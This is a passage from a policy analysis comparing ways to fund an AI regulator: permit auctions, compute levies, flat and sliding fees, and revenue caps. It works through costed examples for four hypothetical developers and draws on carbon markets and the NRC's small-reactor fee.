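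Later work mostly adds to the case for limits on quantity, with conditions. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Kang (2026) lets the regulator choose any pricing schedule. The regulator knows the average harm per unit but not which users cause more of it, and wants the policy that does best in the worst case. For a harmful activity, that policy is a ceiling on how much each user may consume. A uniform tax can do better if the regulator knows how harm varies with demand. Kang shows this for vaccination subsidies, and the same reasoning applied to harms would favour a tax when the heaviest users do less harm per unit than others. In AI, the heaviest users are training the most capable models, so they seem more likely to do more harm per unit. Because Kang's ceiling applies to each user separately, the result supports a limit per developer more directly than a market in permits. The model also assumes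 a very large number of users and a known average harm, and neither assumption holds for frontier AI.

*Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2016) models a government that learns with a delay and keeps revising its policy. If firms can trade permits across years, quantity limits always outperform prices in the model, provided the government sets both to maximise expected net benefits. Quantity limits would therefore suit a field where a cap could be out of date within months, but only if developers can save permits.

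The choice between a levy and a cap also depends on how many governments are involved. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) found that when several governments act separately and their uncertainties are independent, each should apply the 1974 rule to its own costs and benefits. A state such as New York would bear only part of any worldwide harm from its developers, so its own harm curve would be flatter. It might therefore sensibly prefer a levy where a cap would be better for the world as a whole.

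### Permit markets proposed for AI

Three proposals from 2026 apply the idea to AI, and each caps something different.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an opinion article by Christoph for the World Economic Forum, contains the proposal closest to a training permit. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the compute available for them, and auction permits that developers could resell. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 for strong safeguards would need permits for only 4 × 10^27 FLOP to use 5 × 10^27, while one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP to use 1.2 × 10^27. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme, and the auction money would pay for auditing and testing in countries that lack them.

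Like the risk discount that Google suggested to Ofcom, the multiplier rewards developers for investing in safety. It also loosens the cap. If all four developers earned a multiplier of 0.8, permits for 9 × 10^27 FLOP would allow 11.25 × 10^27 FLOP of actual training. Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and lists other problems, including developers splitting their work to stay below the thresholds.

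Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would cap the power used to run models for consumers, to cut energy use and help small companies compete. They would leave training uncapped because they think a cap on compute for development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". Their scheme would not cover Developer C, which has no customers.

Under this scheme, the government gives companies free allowances. A company's allowance is its past compute use in FLOP, multiplied by a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP and an adjustment factor. A company that exactly meets the benchmark can therefore keep using as much compute as before, and one that beats it has spare allowances to sell or save.

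They model a company that weighs better performance against the cost of compute. If x is the compute used, a is its cost per unit and k describes how quickly errors fall with more compute, the company chooses x to maximise −x^(−k) − ax. With permits trading at price b, using a unit also means not selling it. The best choices are:

- without permits, x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))
- with permits, x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

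If k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01, the company uses 10 units without the scheme and about 7.1 with it. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that the scheme provably reduces compute and can leave a company better off if its free allowance is large enough. In this example, the company gains if its free allowance is more than about 8.3 units.

The allowance doesn't appear in the second formula, so a company given 5 units and one given 50 both use 7.1 and differ only in how many they buy or sell. All of the reduction comes from b, which is fixed in the model but would depend on the supply of permits in a real market. If every company were identical and received 10 units, all would want to sell and none to buy, so the price would fall to zero and each would go back to using 10. If each received 5, the price would rise to 0.03. The model also covers only one year and leaves out saved allowances, so it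 doesn't capture the incentive free allocation gives companies to use more this year because they can expect a larger allowance later.

The largest scheme is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues that the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". Governments agree to limit the production of computing hardware and robots, and auction permits to build them. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a limit of fourfold growth in production a year and a US cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents by 2032, when a robot permit costs about $200,000. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the scenario, give the growth limit as one doubling a year. The proceeds fund a "Citizen's Dividend", worth $45,000 in 2032. Permits for all 80 million robots at that price would raise $16 trillion, roughly enough to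 pay $45,000 to each of 340 million Americans.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find that these permits amount to a tax on capital combined with a basic income that rises with permit revenue. They think the permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax because companies must buy them before building anything. The permits would spread the proceeds, but ownership of chips and robots would stay concentrated.

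If permits applied to hardware, nobody would have to decide which FLOP count as training, and a developer couldn't avoid the charge by calling a run an experiment. But the charge would also fall on chips that only serve users, and it would depend on knowing where the chips are. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the AI 2040 plan needs declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, and that many of the necessary verification systems don't exist yet, according to the project's own assessment.

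### What went wrong in carbon markets

The European Union issued too many permits when it opened its carbon market in 2005. Prices crashed, and critics said the market had failed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions the market covers have since fallen by about 47%. That figure doesn't separate the market's effect from that of other climate policies, but it does show that a permit market can survive a bad start.

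An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. In the example above, the permits would become worthless if demand for compute fell just 10% short of the forecast, and better algorithms could cause that within weeks. The regulator could just as easily issue too few permits. If developers wanted four times as much compute a year later, permits for 9 × 10^27 FLOP would cover less than a quarter of it. The regulator could collect $2 billion in one year and nothing in the next, so it would need another way to pay its staff.

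An auction among four developers would be a very thin market compared with carbon markets, which have thousands of participants, and the largest developer, A, could move the price by itself. If all four bid honestly, A buys 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP of permits at $225 million per 10^27 and pays about $1 billion. If A instead bids for only 4 × 10^27, that leaves 5 × 10^27 for the other three, which is as much as they would want if permits were free, so the price drops to zero. A saves about $1 billion by giving up compute worth about $170 million to it.

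A minimum price of $225 million per 10^27 FLOP would stop this because A would gain nothing by holding back, but the scheme would then work like a compute levy with a cap on total compute. A government could also set a maximum price by promising to sell extra permits at, say, $450 million per 10^27 FLOP. This would protect developers from a price spike, but total compute would no longer be guaranteed to stay under the cap. Kang notes that economists have studied such hybrids since the 1970s.

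The richest company might also buy permits to keep them from others. B could buy the whole supply at the expected price for about 0.5% of its group revenue, and at five times that price for about 2.5%. D would struggle to outbid it, even if D had the better idea for a model. Hoarding is cheaper if permits last for several years, because the hoarder can still use or sell them later. Permits that expire each year would discourage hoarding, but they would also remove the trading over time that Pizer and Prest's result depends on. A limit on each corporate group's share would interfere less with that trading, although A needs half of the supply just to carry on as it is.

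Trading has another drawback even if nobody hoards permits. It treats 10^26 FLOP in one model as interchangeable with 10^26 FLOP in another. *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* (Williams) shows that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. A developer that bought every permit could put 9 × 10^27 FLOP into one run, about 18 times as much as Grok 4 took. Total compute would stay within the cap, but the risk would probably exceed what the cap was meant to allow.

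A separate ceiling on each run would prevent that. It would also be easier to enforce, because an inspector would only need to know whether a run exceeds the ceiling. Weitzman gives this as a practical reason for preferring quantities when continuous measurement is difficult. Tradable permits lack this advantage because a permit has to cover every FLOP, so the regulator needs as accurate a count as it would for a levy.

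Governments also have to decide who gets the first permits. Bornstein and Bedi describe how the carbon markets in the EU, China, California and South Korea give many away, mainly so that companies won't move to places with looser rules. The simplest method, grandfathering, gives each company permits for a fixed share of its past emissions. If the four developers got permits for 90% of their past compute, developer A's permits would be worth about $1 billion. A laboratory founded the following year would get none, and would have to pay its established rivals about $22.5 million for enough permits to train one model with 10^26 FLOP. Developers that expected such a scheme would also have a reason to train more beforehand.

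Countries would have the same argument with each other. According to the LessWrong review of *AI 2040*, the caps would probably be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many each country already has.

### A flat fee plus a compute levy

Combining charges is a smaller step than an auction, and regulators already do it. New York charges banks two-part assessments, and the NRC charges both hourly and annual fees.

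If each of the four developers paid $10 million plus $6 million per 10^27 FLOP, the fixed fees would raise $40 million and the compute levies $60 million.

| Developer | Fixed part | Compute part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| B | $10 million | $21 million | $31 million |
| C | $10 million | $7.2 million | $17.2 million |
| D | $10 million | $1.8 million | $11.8 million |

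The fixed part makes errors in the FLOP count matter less. If A reports 23% less compute than it used, which the European Commission's 30% tolerance would allow, it saves $3.9 million instead of the $6.5 million it would save under a pure levy. The regulator's income is also steadier, because 40% of it doesn't depend on how much anyone trains. Because of the compute part, D pays less than half of what it would under an equal flat fee.

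A mixed charge also keeps some of the weakness of each part. A newcomer that trains one model with 10^26 FLOP pays $10.6 million, which adds nearly 5% to the cost of its run, compared with about 0.4% under the levy alone. The regulator also still has to measure compute, even though compute now determines only part of the bill.

The $10 million figure is arbitrary. D would pay $3 million with no fixed part, and $25 million with a fixed part of $25 million, which would leave nothing to raise from compute. Legislators would therefore determine D's bill by deciding how much of the charge is fixed.

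They could tie the fixed part to costs instead. At the earlier estimate of $1.25 million per review, the regulator would bill A $5 million for its four models, B $3.75 million, C $1.25 million and D $2.5 million, then split the remaining $87.5 million in proportion to compute. The totals would be $48.8 million for A, $34.4 million for B, $11.8 million for C and $5.1 million for D. This is easier to defend in court as a fee for a service, but it is close to a pure levy because reviews are a small part of the budget.

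A charge can also combine compute and revenue. If half of the budget follows compute and half follows AI revenue, A pays $66.3 million, B $25.8 million, C $6 million and D $2 million. C now pays something, and so does a developer that distils a rival's model with little compute and earns a lot from it, as long as it still needs a permit. Any trick for lowering one measure saves half as much as it would under a charge based on that measure alone. But officials must audit two difficult figures, and developers can dispute both.

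### The sliding fee for small reactors

The NRC already has a formula for charging payers of very different sizes. In 2016 it replaced its equal annual fee for small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build in factories and operators could install several to a site.

The agency explained in the Federal Register (2016) that a site with twelve small modules would have paid twelve full fees under the old rule, almost $54 million a year. Fort Calhoun, then the smallest reactor in operation, paid about $4.5 million. Counting all the modules at a site as one reactor would have helped only the largest sites. A site with a single module would have paid about $31,000 per megawatt, compared with about $2,600 at a site with twelve.

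The agency instead based the fee on a site's total thermal capacity, the heat its reactors can produce. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Annual fees* section gives the current formula. With the amounts for fiscal year 2025, it works out as follows.

| Thermal capacity of the site | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 megawatts | $96,800 |
| 20 to 250 megawatts | $96,800 plus about $498 for each megawatt above 20 |
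| 250 to 2,000 megawatts | $211,400 plus about $2,919 for each megawatt above 250 |
| 2,000 to 4,500 megawatts | $5,319,000, the same as a large reactor |

A site with one 160-megawatt module would pay about $167,000, and a site with twelve would pay about $5.1 million. The fee depends on the site's total capacity, so an operator can't change it by dividing the same capacity into more or fewer reactors.

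The NRC also considered a fee based on each reactor's risk to the public. It dropped the idea because the necessary risk assessments would have been too complex and might have cost too much. It also didn't know what overseeing a small reactor would cost, because none was operating. It argued that capacity should roughly match the economic benefit a company gets from its licence, and promised to reconsider once it had actual cost data. Westinghouse, which makes reactors, objected that existing plants would be subsidising new ones. The agency replied that any new payer lowers everyone else's fee, and that charging a small reactor less would cost each existing plant at most about 1% of its annual fee.

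A similar fee for AI could be $4 million for up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, then rise linearly to a maximum of $40 million at 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A and B would each pay $40 million, C $16 million and D $4 million.

Under this charge, D pays less than a sixth of what it would under an equal flat fee. The regulator doesn't need an accurate compute count for the biggest developers, because A could understate its compute by 23%, or even 40%, and still owe the maximum. Counting compute per developer also removes arguments about how many models A has trained.

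However, once a developer's bill reaches the maximum, extra compute adds nothing to it, so the fee can't discourage the largest runs. Between the minimum and maximum, accurate measurement matters more than under a plain levy, since each 10^26 FLOP changes the bill by $1.33 million instead of $1 million. Westinghouse's objection is also stronger with so few payers, because cutting D's bill from $25 million to $4 million moves $21 million onto other developers. The cost of a discount for one small reactor is spread over more than 90 plants.

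### Later payment, caps and discounts

A government worried about charging C before it has any income could let C postpone its $12 million compute levy, with interest, until its first sales. The regulator still has to pay its staff this year, so the other three would cover the gap, with A paying $56.8 million, B $39.8 million and D $3.4 million. They'd get the extra back if C launched a product. If C failed, or only ever used its models internally, it would end up paying nothing, as it does under a turnover charge.

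C hardly needs the help at this rate, because $12 million is less than half a percent of its training spending. Postponement makes more sense at the corrective rate, at which C would owe $270 million. Even then, a test based on cash in the bank would identify companies in difficulty better than one based on revenue.

Bornstein and Bedi mention a refundable deposit, which an AI company would get back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems. Unlike a charge based on compute or revenue, this ties what the company pays to actual harm. But the regulator can't spend a deposit it may have to return, and a developer waiting for its refund has a reason to keep quiet about incidents.

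A revenue cap protects small developers from a bill they can't afford, but it also exempts any developer without revenue. Suppose the law limits the flat-plus-compute charge above to 1% of a developer's revenue. D's bill falls from $11.8 million to $6 million, as intended. C's falls from $17.2 million to nothing because it has no revenue. A and B must cover the missing $23 million, which raises their bills to about $53 million and $41 million. The EU's cap on its platform fees has the same flaw, because companies without profits pay nothing.

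The law could count money raised from investors as well as revenue when setting the limit. If C had raised $3 billion that year, its limit would be $30 million and it would pay its share in full. Only D's bill would then be capped, and A would pay $42.6 million, B $33 million, C $18.3 million and D $6 million. Investment is harder to define than revenue, though, because a parent company can fund its laboratory through internal transfers that never appear as a share sale, as B presumably would.

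Risk discounts address a different problem, which is that compute is a poor guide to danger. Applying Christoph's multiplier to the levy, with 0.8 for A, 1.5 for C and 1 for the others, gives bills of $41.7 million, $36.5 million, $18.8 million and $3.1 million. The multiplier could also correct for the type of data a model handles, since *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that training compute differs vastly between data types.

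The discount needs a rating that developers will accept, and nuclear regulators, with decades of experience assessing risk, decided that a risk-based fee wasn't worth the trouble. Cost recovery also weakens the incentive to improve safeguards. If all four developers improved theirs and earned a multiplier of 0.8, the rate would rise by a quarter and everyone would pay the same as before. A developer gains only by being safer than its rivals, or by persuading the assessor that it is. With a fixed corrective rate or a permit price, each developer would keep the whole benefit of its own improvement.

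### What each developer would pay

The table gives the bills in millions of dollars. Every method except the last two raises $100 million, though some rows are slightly off because of rounding. The auction row is based on honest bids, a cap of 9 × 10^27 FLOP, and each developer cutting its compute by 10%.

| Method | A: sells access | B: conglomerate | C: no product | D: small, publishes its weights |
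|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per developer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Flat fee per model | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Flat fee in two size bands | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Turnover charge on group revenue | 11.1 | 88.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Turnover charge on AI revenue | 82.5 | 16.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Compute levy on all compute | 50 | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| Compute levy above 10^26 FLOP per model | 51.1 | 35.6 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
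| Compute levy with C's share postponed | 56.8 | 39.8 | 0 for now | 3.4 |
| Compute levy with risk multipliers | 41.7 | 36.5 | 18.8 | 3.1 |
| $10 million each plus compute | 40 | 31 | 17.2 | 11.8 |
| The same, capped at 1% of revenue | 53.0 | 41.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| The same, capped at 1% of revenue and investment | 42.6 | 33.0 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Review costs plus compute | 48.8 | 34.4 | 11.8 | 5.1 |
| Half by compute, half by AI revenue | 66.3 | 25.8 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
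| Sliding fee with a minimum and a maximum | 40 | 40 | 16 | 4 |
| Auction at $225 million per 10^27 FLOP | 1,012.5 | 708.8 | 243.0 | 60.8 |
| Free permits for 90% of past compute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
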